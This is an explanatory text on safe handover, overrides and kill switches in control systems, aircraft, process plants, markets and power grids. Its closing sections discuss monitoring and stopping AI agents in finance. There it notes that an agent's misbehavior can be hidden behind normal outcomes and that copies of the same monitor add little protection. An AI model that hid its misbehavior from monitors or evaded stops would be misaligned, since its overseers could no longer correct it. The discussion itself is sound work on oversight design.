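Bumpless transfer suits planned handovers, but if the active controller has failed, a fallback that tracks its output copies the fault. For example, a faulty controller might push the unstable plant with a = 0.5 outwards at a strength of 1 when the deviation is already 1. A fallback with u = −1·x that starts from its own output reduces the deviation immediately. If it starts from the faulty push and fades that out with a time constant of one second, the deviation first grows to 1.56. A fallback should therefore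 stop tracking as soon as the monitor detects a fault, even if this makes the actuator jump.

### How two stable controllers can make an unstable system

Switching can also do harm when both controllers are sound. TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems* gives an example with two matrices, which can stand for one plant under two different controllers:

Controller 1: dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10·x₂, dx₂/dt = −100·x₁ − x₂

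Controller 2: dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 100·x₂, dx₂/dt = −10·x₁ − x₂

Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i. If time is measured in seconds, the plant swings about five times a second under either controller alone, and the size of the swings halves every 0.69 seconds. Suppose a supervisor uses controller 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and controller 2 whenever they have the same sign.

| Time | x₁ | x₂ | Controller until the next line |
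|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 s | 0 | −3.0 | 2 |
| 0.10 s | −9.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.15 s | 0 | 27 | 2 |
| 0.20 s | 82 | 0 | 1 |

The deviation triples from one switch to the next and is about 60,000 times its original size after half a second. Under controller 1, the plant's path is a slowly shrinking ellipse about three times as tall as it is wide, and under controller 2 the ellipse lies on its side. Each controller increases the deviation for a quarter of a swing and would shrink it in the next quarter, but the supervisor always switches just before the shrinking starts.

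*Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) treats stability under arbitrary switching and under restricted switching as two of the field's three basic problems. The usual restriction is a dwell time, a minimum time between switches. In the example, neither controller can stretch a deviation by more than a factor of √10, or about 3.16, and both shrink it as e^(−t). If each controller stays in control for more than 1.15 seconds, the deviation is smaller at each switch than at the one before.

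Hespanha and Morse show in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that, for linear systems, the minimum dwell time only has to hold on average. A few quick switches do no lasting harm if long enough intervals make up for them. This matters for an override because a fixed dwell time would sometimes delay an urgent stop. In the example, a supervisor may switch from controller 1 to controller 2 at any moment, provided it then stays with controller 2 for at least 2.3 seconds. In general, a supervisor should switch to a fallback immediately and wait before switching back.

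Requiring a minimum dwell time between switches is riskier for nonlinear plants than for linear ones. Hespanha and Morse warn that keeping a controller in the loop for a fixed time can let a nonlinear plant's state diverge before the time is up. Tanwani (2022), in *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, adds that for some nonlinear systems no dwell time guarantees stability.

Designers can avoid the timing problem if they find a single energy-like quantity V that decreases whichever controller is active. The deviation then shrinks regardless of the order and timing of the switches. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues report in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that such a V exists for every switched linear system that is exponentially stable under arbitrary switching, but that it can have a very complicated shape, which makes it hard to find.

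Testing a handover under one switching schedule doesn't show that it is stable under others. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Switched Systems with Lower and Upper Bounds* (2024) constructs a system that is stable when it switches at exactly fixed intervals but unstable when some switches may come late. A team that tests a handover on a bench with perfect timing should repeat the test with the delays of the real network and computers.

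### The Simplex architecture

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha describes the Simplex architecture, the best-known arrangement for using a controller that is not fully trusted. A monitor switches between that main controller and a simple, trusted fallback. Engineers now call such arrangements "runtime assurance".

The designers start with the fallback, keeping it simple enough to verify thoroughly even though it may be slower or less efficient than the main controller. They then calculate its recoverable region, leaving out any state from which the plant would cross a damage limit while recovering. This region is often smaller than the actuators would allow, as with the pendulum controller described earlier.

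The main controller proposes an action at every step, and the monitor predicts where the plant could be by the next check. If every possible state is inside the fallback's region, the monitor passes the action on. Otherwise it discards the action and connects the fallback. The fallback keeps control until the plant is well inside the region and, usually, a person has agreed to restart the main controller.

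The main controller can have more freedom if the monitor checks more often. For the unstable plant with a = 0.5, suppose both controllers use the same actuator, with an authority of 2, and the main controller might push outwards at full strength until the next check. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the monitor can wait until the deviation is 3.6 before switching. With one check a second, it has to switch at 0.85, which would interrupt a lot of harmless operation.

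With this arrangement, engineers only have to verify the fallback, the monitor, the switch and the model behind the region, which is much less work than proving the main controller correct. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller used control laws based on those of the older 747.

Simplex does not cover faults outside the main controller. If the monitor and the fallback read the same broken sensor as the main controller, the monitor may not switch when it should. Simplex also can't protect against a hazard that its designers didn't account for when they defined the region. The Cruise car's stop from the previous section would have passed any check based only on the car's speed and position.

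### Safety filters

A Simplex monitor replaces the whole controller. A safety filter changes the controller's output only as much as safety requires. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, describe how to build one from a function h(x) that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The filter enforces

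dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large, so the plant may approach the edge quickly. At the edge, h is zero, so the plant may not move any further out. At every step, the filter picks the push closest to the one the controller asked for that still satisfies the inequality.

Suppose the unstable plant must not exceed a deviation of 3. Then h = 3 − x, and with γ = 1 the inequality becomes

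u ≤ 3 − 1.5·x

| Deviation x | Largest outward push allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 (no restriction, since the actuator can only give 2) |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 2.5 | must push inwards by at least 0.75 |
| 3 | must push inwards by at least 1.5 |

If a controller is stuck at a full outward push of 2, the filter first intervenes when the deviation reaches 0.67. The deviation then gradually approaches 3 without reaching it.

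The designers must choose a limit at which the actuator is strong enough to hold the plant. With a limit of 5, the filter would need an inward push of 2.5 at the edge, and the actuator can only supply 2. The filter also depends on an accurate model. If the plant's real growth rate is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same stuck controller drives the plant out of bounds, because the filter pushes back too weakly until the actuator reaches its maximum. Designers therefore need to leave a margin for model errors and disturbances. Even a filter that keeps the plant within the limit may not bring it back to its target. With the stuck controller, it would hold the deviation near 3 indefinitely, so the system still needs a way to replace that controller.

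### The F-16's automatic recovery

The US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in 2014. It's an unusual case of runtime assurance because the untrusted controller is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixated on a target.

The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started a recovery now, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the recovery path is about to touch a buffer above the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, and then gives control back to the pilot. Because it waits until almost the last moment, it doesn't interfere with a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

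Auto GCAS has a good record. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived steeply at full power. His instructor radioed him to recover, but Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up before he had regained full control. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is easy if the pilot was unconscious but harder if the pilot was distracted.

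False activations are the main danger of such a system. An unexpected pull-up could cause a collision in close formation or spoil an attack, and pilots who expect false activations may switch the system off. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. They accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes in exchange for fewer false activations, and they let the pilot override a recovery.

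There is less evidence on how well this worked than on saves. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. In the first year of the study, pilots generally trusted the system and tended to blame its faults on hardware. This suggests false activations were not common enough to turn pilots against it. But interviews can't measure the rate of false activations per flight hour, and the Air Force has publicised the saves far more than any such rate.

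Auto GCAS acts through the aircraft's own flight control computers. It protects against a failing pilot but would not help if those computers failed.

### Voting and shared design faults

Designers who need protection against failing computers usually start with voting. Three channels survive one failure and five survive two, by the 2f + 1 rule from the section on switching a controller off. Stein notes that engineers often claim four channels are enough to survive two failures. The claim holds only if the failures come one at a time and the system isolates the first before the second occurs.

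Each channel sends the voter a number rather than a yes or no. Healthy channels differ slightly, so the voter needs a threshold for disagreement. It will reject healthy channels if the threshold is too tight and let a faulty channel affect the actuator if it is too loose. Linking the channels so that they process identical data removes this problem, but the links then have to be extremely reliable too. If failed channels can send different values to different neighbours, the healthy channels need a total of at least 3f + 1 channels to agree on what was sent, where f is the number of failed channels.

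Voting can't catch the design errors that identical channels share, which Stein calls "generic faults", because every channel produces the same wrong output and the outputs still agree. Even a small share of such faults greatly reduces the benefit of voting. In the earlier example of three channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, suppose one failure in a hundred affects all three at once. The vote then fails about once in a million hours, more than 30 times as often as with independent failures.

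The usual way to guard against a fault shared by every channel is to make some channels different. The X-29 had three digital channels and three analogue backups with very basic control laws. On the Airbus A320, according to Stein, two channels used one brand of microprocessor and two used another, and separate teams wrote the software in different programming languages. Dissimilar channels disagree more in normal operation, so the voter that compares them must have looser thresholds.

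Different teams can still make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than independence would predict. The programmers had often mishandled the same difficult inputs. Student programs may not represent professional work, though professionals also find the same parts of a problem hard. A backup that does a simpler job, like the X-29's, probably gives more protection than a second attempt at the same job.

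### Separate safety systems in industry

Chemical plants and refineries go further and separate the safety function from the controller. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which brings it to a safe state. For the tank, the safety system might be a separate level switch that closes a second inlet valve through its own wiring and logic. A fault in the controller should not be able to disable the safety system.

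A safety system spends nearly all its time waiting, so a failure can stay hidden until someone tests it or needs it. Let λ be the rate of dangerous hidden failures and T the time between tests. A failure occurs on average halfway between two tests and then stays there for half the interval, so the average chance that the system fails on demand is about

λ·T/2

With one dangerous hidden failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the average probability that the safety system fails when needed is 0.0044, or 0.44%. If the plant needs the safety system once every ten years on average, the test interval has the following effect.

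| Test interval | Chance of failing on demand | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.11% | 9,100 years |
| 1 year | 0.44% | 2,300 years |
| 5 years | 2.2% | 460 years |

IEC 61511 groups safety functions into integrity levels. With yearly testing, this system falls in level 2, which means a 0.1% to 1% chance of failing when needed, but the same equipment drops to level 1 if it is tested only every five years. A plant that postpones tests to avoid downtime therefore weakens its safety system, even though every component may still be working.

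A second, identical shut-off system helps less if some failures affect both systems. With yearly tests, the chance that both are out of order when needed would be about 0.003% if they failed independently. If 5% of the failures affect both, because of the same corrosion or the same technician's mistake, the chance rises to about 0.024%.

The calculation assumes that whatever causes the demand leaves the safety system intact. Suppose the tank's controller and its safety system share a level sensor, and one dangerous overfill in ten starts because that sensor sticks at a low reading. The safety system then fails in all of those cases, so its chance of failing on demand is at least 10%, and an accident occurs about once a century. The shared sensor cancels most of the benefit of careful testing. The safety system therefore has to be independent along the whole path from sensor to actuator, including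 its power supply and the people who maintain it.

### When the person is the one who fails

Separate hardware doesn't settle whether a person should be able to override it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to leave people with the tasks they are worst at. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the result and take over when it fails. But people can't monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when little changes. Their manual skills also fade without practice, and the controller hands over when the plant is behaving abnormally and skill matters most. A good controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

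The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 supports the stronger objection that a human override can turn a minor fault into a disaster. The reactor shut down automatically after its main feedwater pumps stopped. A relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system signalled the valve to close, so the operators believed it had closed.

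About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. The water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, was rising. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so within a few minutes they shut off one pump and throttled back the other. The level was actually rising because water was boiling elsewhere in the circuit. The leak went on for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded in 1979 that the accident would have remained relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

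Another trained crew had already drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same misleading instrument, so the mistake can't be put down to one poor crew. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio also cut back emergency cooling after a relief valve stuck open. They found the leak after about 20 minutes, and the reactor had been running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that operators needed new instructions, but these had not reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

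Dividing authority by function is better than taking the override away from people. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why people need an override, since its automatic function was at fault and pilots saved one flight by disconnecting it. Machines should start protective actions needed within seconds, and people should always be able to start them earlier. People are more useful for slower decisions, such as working out what has happened, choosing between safe states and deciding when to restart.

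The hard case is stopping a protective action that is already running, where the right rule depends on the system being controlled. Pilots should be able to cut out MCAS immediately and without giving a reason, because an aircraft can fly without it. A hot reactor needs cooling, so operators should need evidence that the extra water is no longer necessary before they shut it off. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators of plants of the same design to keep the emergency pumps running until, among other conditions, the cooling water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. During the accident, the pressure was low and falling while the level rose, so under this test the operators would have had to leave the pumps alone.

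Such a condition can be wrong, for example if its temperature sensor fails. Operators then need a way to bypass it, but doing so should require a second measurement or a second person, because both accidents began with someone trusting a single reading.

### Who may disable what

The following rule divides authority according to what would happen if the person or device were wrong.

| Who | May act alone to | Needs something more to |
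|---|---|---|
| Main controller | run the plant within its limits | change or reset any protection (never allowed) |
| Automatic protection | cut out or replace the main controller | hand control back (a person's consent) |
| Operator | start any protective action, or cut out a function the plant can do without | stop a protective action the plant may still need (an independent measurement that it is safe) |
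| Maintenance technician | test a safety channel that has a working substitute | bypass the last working channel (a second person's approval and another safeguard in place) |
| Engineer | propose a new threshold or program | install it (an independent review and a test) |

An operator can safely disconnect the main controller of an unstable plant only if the same switch connects the fallback. Where possible, hardware should enforce the requirement for a second person's approval, as with the two-key bypass that engineers added to RBMK reactors after Chernobyl.

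Physical locks help only if people use them. In 2017, attackers installed malware, later known as Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a key switch that could block changes to their programs, but according to Schneider Electric, which made them, someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. The attack was discovered because the malware apparently caused a fault that made the safety system shut down the plant. A key left in the wrong position should set off an alarm, just as an open bypass should.

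Whenever someone disables equipment, there needs to be a record that doesn't rely on that person's memory. Eight minutes into the accident at Three Mile Island, operators found that two valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed. Workers had probably left them closed after a test two days earlier, and a maintenance tag covered one of the indicator lights. Investigators did not think the delay changed the outcome much, but the problem distracted the crew when they were already fully occupied.

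The switch should automatically record the time, the function disabled and who disabled it, and that person should then add the reason. The main controller must not be able to alter this log. A display should show every disabled function for as long as it is off, based on the actual position of the valve or switch rather than the command sent to it. Each incoming shift should confirm the list. The second Lion Air crew would also have learned from such a list what had worked the day before. Every bypass should have an expiry time, after which the protection returns automatically. If its sudden return could upset the plant, an alarm should sound at expiry instead and continue until someone restores the protection.

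## Placing intervention points in markets and power grids

Most of the examples so far have one plant and one main controller. A market or a power grid has thousands of controllers, owned by different firms and reacting to conditions the others create. The whole system can be unstable even if each controller is stable alone, and stopping one changes the load on the rest.

### When stable units make an unstable whole

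Suppose a system has N identical units, each with its own controller. A unit by itself has a growth rate of −0.5 per second, but a deviation in one unit also pushes every other unit the same way with a strength of 0.1:

dx₁/dt = −0.5·x₁ + 0.1·(x₂ + x₃ + … + x_N)

If all the units deviate together, the growth rate is −0.5 + 0.1·(N − 1).

| Number of units | Growth rate (per second) | What a shared deviation does |
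|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | halves every 1.4 s |
| 4 | −0.2 | halves every 3.5 s |
| 6 | 0 | stays where it is |
| 12 | +0.6 | doubles every 1.2 s |

Testing any single unit gives the result in the first row, however many units there are. To stabilise twelve units, an operator could halt seven, leaving five with a growth rate of −0.1. Or the operator could keep all twelve running and split them into three groups of four by cutting the links between groups, which gives each group a growth rate of −0.2. Cutting links has a drawback too, because regions of a grid share reserves and traders on one exchange rely on prices from another.

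Halting a unit can also overload its neighbours. If five power lines share a load equally and each carries 75% of its capacity, losing one raises the other four to 94%. Losing a second raises the remaining three to 125%, and their protection then disconnects them too.

### Knight Capital's runaway router

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

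The program was a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. Without the counter, Power Peg had no feedback on how many shares it had bought or sold, so it would keep sending orders after a customer's order was complete.

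In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, that server responded to 212 customer orders by trading without stopping. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which left it with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million.

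Knight had several chances to stop the router. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position build up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average rate of about $148 million a minute, the router would have passed the limit in less than a second. The monitoring display relied on people to notice a problem, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

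Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and the old function started on those servers too. Disconnecting the router first would have been safer because it didn't require a correct diagnosis. SMARS normally handled only about 1% of US share trading, so the market could have kept working without it.

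Disconnecting it would have left Knight with the position it had already built up, much as the cut-out switches on the Boeing 737 MAX left the stabilizer where MCAS had moved it. But disconnecting it after one minute would have limited that position to about $150 million instead of $6.65 billion.

### What the rules on kill functions require

Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which was adopted in November 2010 and meant to prevent this. The EU's main equivalent, RTS 6, has applied to firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018.

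| Task | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Block bad orders before they reach the market | Limits on credit and capital, and checks for wrong prices, wrong sizes and duplicates | Limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages |
| Stop a runaway program | No separate kill function in the text | A kill function that can cancel all the firm's open orders at once, and a limit on repeated trades that disables a strategy until a person re-enables it |
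| Notice trouble | Supervision and regular reviews | Live monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |

The US rule does not mention a kill function, but the SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt its router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, includes among its lessons for other brokers a control that halts a system when it behaves abnormally.

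A function that only cancels open orders would have done little at Knight, where the router, SMARS, kept sending new ones. A kill function must also block new orders, at a point the faulty program can't bypass. Knight had checks in the systems that passed orders to SMARS, but too few on the orders SMARS sent out. Comparing the number of shares in those orders with the number customers had ordered would have revealed the fault within seconds.

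The rule didn't ensure that the stop existed. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the rule. The department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself failed. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. An inspector should ask a firm to demonstrate the stop on a running system, because missing controls don't appear on a list of existing ones.

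### The Flash Crash

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved many firms' trading programs, and most of them were probably working as designed. US share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day when they dropped a further 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

The standard account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) points out that the selling raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster.

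A simple model shows how strong this feedback could be. Let V₀ be the volume that would have occurred anyway, and m the total volume produced by each contract the algorithm sells, including the sale itself and every resale by short-term traders. The algorithm's selling rate s is then

s = 0.09·(V₀ + m·s), so s = 0.09·V₀/(1 − 0.09·m)

If nobody resells the contracts, m is 1 and the feedback speeds up the selling by 10%. If m is 5, the algorithm sells 1.8 times as fast as it would without feedback, and if m is 10, it sells ten times as fast. If m is above about 11, the selling accelerates without limit. Short-term traders resold many contracts that afternoon. In 14 seconds just before the low point, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

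The exchange, CME Group (2010), played down the fund's role, replying that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the fund was selling. But volume is a poor measure of the pressure on prices, since it counts a contract again each time traders pass it on. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives more useful figures for the 13 minutes before the low point. Investors other than short-term traders sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. The fund alone sold 35,000, which is more than the difference of about 30,000.

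At 2:45:28, an automatic function at the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and prices stabilised. The quick recovery suggests that the market was stable once the pause had interrupted the feedback between fast traders, although Drum (2010), in *What caused flash crash*, took the episode as a sign that the market is not inherently very stable. The pause didn't stop the original seller, whose algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW. The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though a single case cannot prove it.

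Other stops made the crash worse. As prices moved sharply, many firms' systems paused trading to protect the firms from losses. Each pause was reasonable for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers for many individual stocks. Some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% above or below the pre-crash price.

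The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some stocks while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this worsened the disruption. The pauses gave more buyers time to arrive, but sellers could go to other exchanges with fewer buyers. The E-Mini traded on a single exchange, so the five-second pause covered its whole market.

Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that paused a stock on every US exchange at once. At first, a price change of 10% within five minutes triggered a five-minute pause. On 24 August 2015, later versions of these breakers halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Because the breakers stopped each stock separately, traders who normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds couldn't do so while some of those shares were halted.

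The length of the pause also matters. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news. Programs can reset in five seconds, but people need longer to find out whether the news is true.

### When traders can see the threshold

Unlike a valve that a trip is about to close, traders can anticipate a halt. If they fear being unable to sell for the rest of the day, they may sell before the market reaches the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In control terms, the early selling pushes in the same direction as the deviation, and the push gets stronger near the threshold.

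China's market-wide circuit breaker, the best-known example, came into force on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January, it fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, saying that it was not the main cause of the falls but had produced a magnet effect, in which investors rush to sell before a halt and so bring it on sooner.

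Traders had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so two days of trading cannot show how much the breaker contributed. Its design was still poor, because anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause had only two percentage points left before the market closed. The US thresholds are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020, the US market reached the first threshold on four days and never reached the second.

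Research on the magnet effect is mixed. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which a breaker makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange clearly accelerated towards the upper daily limit but only weakly towards the lower one, although fear of being locked in should matter most when prices fall. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) studied the US pauses for single stocks and found that the rule's existence alone acts as a safeguard and changes how traders behave. It also found that pauses help the market find a new price but are followed by higher volatility and trading costs.

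A long halt probably creates more fear than a short one, since an investor loses little by being unable to trade for five seconds. Designers can therefore weaken the effect by keeping the first pause short and leaving a wide gap before the next threshold.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within half a minute of the first large disconnection. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published a 49-member expert panel's final report on the blackout. The panel called it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage (ECO News, *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, 2026).

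Grid operators keep voltage within its limits by managing reactive power, which flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. A device that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage near it, and one that supplies it raises the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed or supplied reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, as the rules then required. They did not adjust that proportion when the voltage changed, so they did not act as voltage controllers. The panel found other gaps in voltage control.

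About half an hour before the blackout, the grid began to oscillate. Operators reduced exports to France and connected more lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. Three disconnections followed, removing about 355 megawatts at 12:32:57, 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts a second or two later. Plants that had been absorbing reactive power stopped when they disconnected, so the voltage rose further. The higher voltage then triggered more plants' own protection, which disconnected them.

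The arithmetic resembles that of the Flash Crash. Suppose each disconnected plant raises the voltage by half a kilovolt, and each extra kilovolt disconnects one more plant. Each disconnection then causes half a disconnection on average, and the cascade ends after about two disconnections in total. If each extra kilovolt disconnects more than two plants, the cascade keeps growing. Many plants with similar trip settings can therefore be more dangerous than the same plants with widely spread settings.

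The margin was also small. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of continental Europe, and plants could disconnect at 440. Some small solar installations disconnected even earlier. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports that many of their inverters, which connect the panels to the grid, tripped on high voltage although the transmission grid's voltage could still be acceptable.

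The last automatic defence could not save the grid. When generation falls short, the frequency drops, and relays disconnect customers to bring demand back in line with supply. This is the right response to a power shortage, but it also tends to raise the voltage, which was already too high.

The automatic disconnections turned a voltage problem into a collapse, but only because too little equipment was holding the voltage down. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* counts at least 15 factors that contributed to the blackout. Without the disconnections, the high voltage could have damaged equipment and made the blackout last much longer.

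The blackout also raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy, but Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the government and some experts rejected those doubts. The panel's findings point to how the plants operated. Inverters can regulate voltage if the rules require it, and in June 2025 Spain's regulator approved rules that let wind and solar plants do so. Wider trip settings would also help if the equipment can withstand the voltage.

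### AI agents in finance

Similar problems could arise if many financial firms use AI agents, programs that take actions such as placing orders without asking a person each time. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) examine this in a preliminary monograph, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own. They describe their numbers as illustrative and say fitting their models to real systems is the main open problem.

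One model of contagion assumes that a harmful event at one agent makes events at others more likely. If each event causes η further events on average, the total rate is 1/(1 − η) times the rate without contagion when η is below 1, and it grows without limit when η is 1 or more. Dividing the agents into m isolated groups of equal size reduces η to η/m. For example, a fleet with η = 1.5 is unstable, but two groups with η = 0.75 each are stable, with four times as many events as there would be without contagion. This assumes that all agents influence each other equally and that the groups are completely isolated. Agents that react to the same market price are still connected, even if they never exchange messages.

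Their condition for runtime control, meaning monitoring and intervention while the agents are running, is a version of the deadline calculated earlier. The average time to detect a fault, plus the time to react, must be shorter than the time the agent takes to drift out of its safe range. The average detection time is

Δ·(1/2 + ln(1/α)/D)

where Δ is the time between looks, α is the tolerance for false alarms and D is the amount of evidence each look provides. In their trading example, a monitor looks every 0.1 seconds, with α = 0.001 and D = 0.2. Detection takes 3.5 seconds and reaction 0.05, while the agent needs 20 seconds to reach its limit. By the same formula, the monitor has to look at least every 0.57 seconds. With a look every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes.

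The condition is easier to meet than for an unstable plant, because the agent in the model drifts at a constant speed, so doubling the distance to the limit doubles the time available. The formula also gives only the average detection time, and some faults will take much longer.

In the monograph, Nagaraj and Lee recommend monitoring what an agent attempts, before any gate blocks it, as well as what happens, because a controller that keeps the outcome normal can hide evidence of the agent's misbehavior. They also show why copies of the same monitor add little. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors cuts the error variance only to 60% of one monitor's, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 50.5%.

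### Can a stop help against irreversible harm?

The monograph's most striking claim is that no intervention at runtime can reduce the chance of an irreversible catastrophe. If such events occur at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one in a period T is

1 − e^(−Λ·T)

According to Nagaraj and Lee, this chance does not depend on the number of monitors or the power to intervene. Only prevention, such as removing an agent's ability to make a certain payment, reduces it.

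The result depends on the paper's explicit assumption that the irreversible act takes no time and that no intervention changes how often such acts occur or whether the agent is misbehaving. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption. The paper's simulations show the same catastrophe rate under every monitoring policy, but they cannot test the assumption because it is built into them.

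The assumption fits a single act that comes without warning, but not a faulty agent that keeps acting until someone stops it. Suppose such an agent makes an irreversible mistake once an hour on average. The chance of at least one mistake is 63% if it runs for an hour, but only 1.7% if a monitor halts it after a minute. Knight, for example, made 4 million trades, and Nagaraj and Lee treat a completed trade as irreversible. A stop triggered by the first trade couldn't have prevented that trade, but a stop after a minute could have prevented most of the others.

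They defend the assumption by pointing out that a controller learns of an instantaneous act only when it happens, but warning signs may come earlier, like the 97 e-mails at Knight. They also accept that intervention can work if the act takes time, as when a payment has to wait for confirmation. They count adding such a delay as prevention, so part of the disagreement is about terminology. A waiting period prevents the act only if someone can cancel it before the period ends.

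The advice to put hard limits on irreversible actions is still sound. A limit on the size of each order works even if every monitor fails. But small orders can add up to a large loss, so the gate that checks orders also needs a limit on their total and a way to block all of them.

### Where to place a stop and how much to halt

A stop belongs after the last component that could go wrong and before the action takes effect. At Knight Capital, that was between the router and the exchanges. A stop there can act even when nobody knows which program is at fault.

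The stop should be large enough to interrupt the whole feedback loop. Disconnecting one router was enough for Knight's fault, because the router could keep trading without anyone else reacting to it. In the Flash Crash, many firms' programs were reacting to one another, so the exchange had to pause all trading in the contract. If the same asset can trade elsewhere, the pause has to cover those venues too. A halt larger than the loop also stops controllers that are working properly and may overload whatever is still running.

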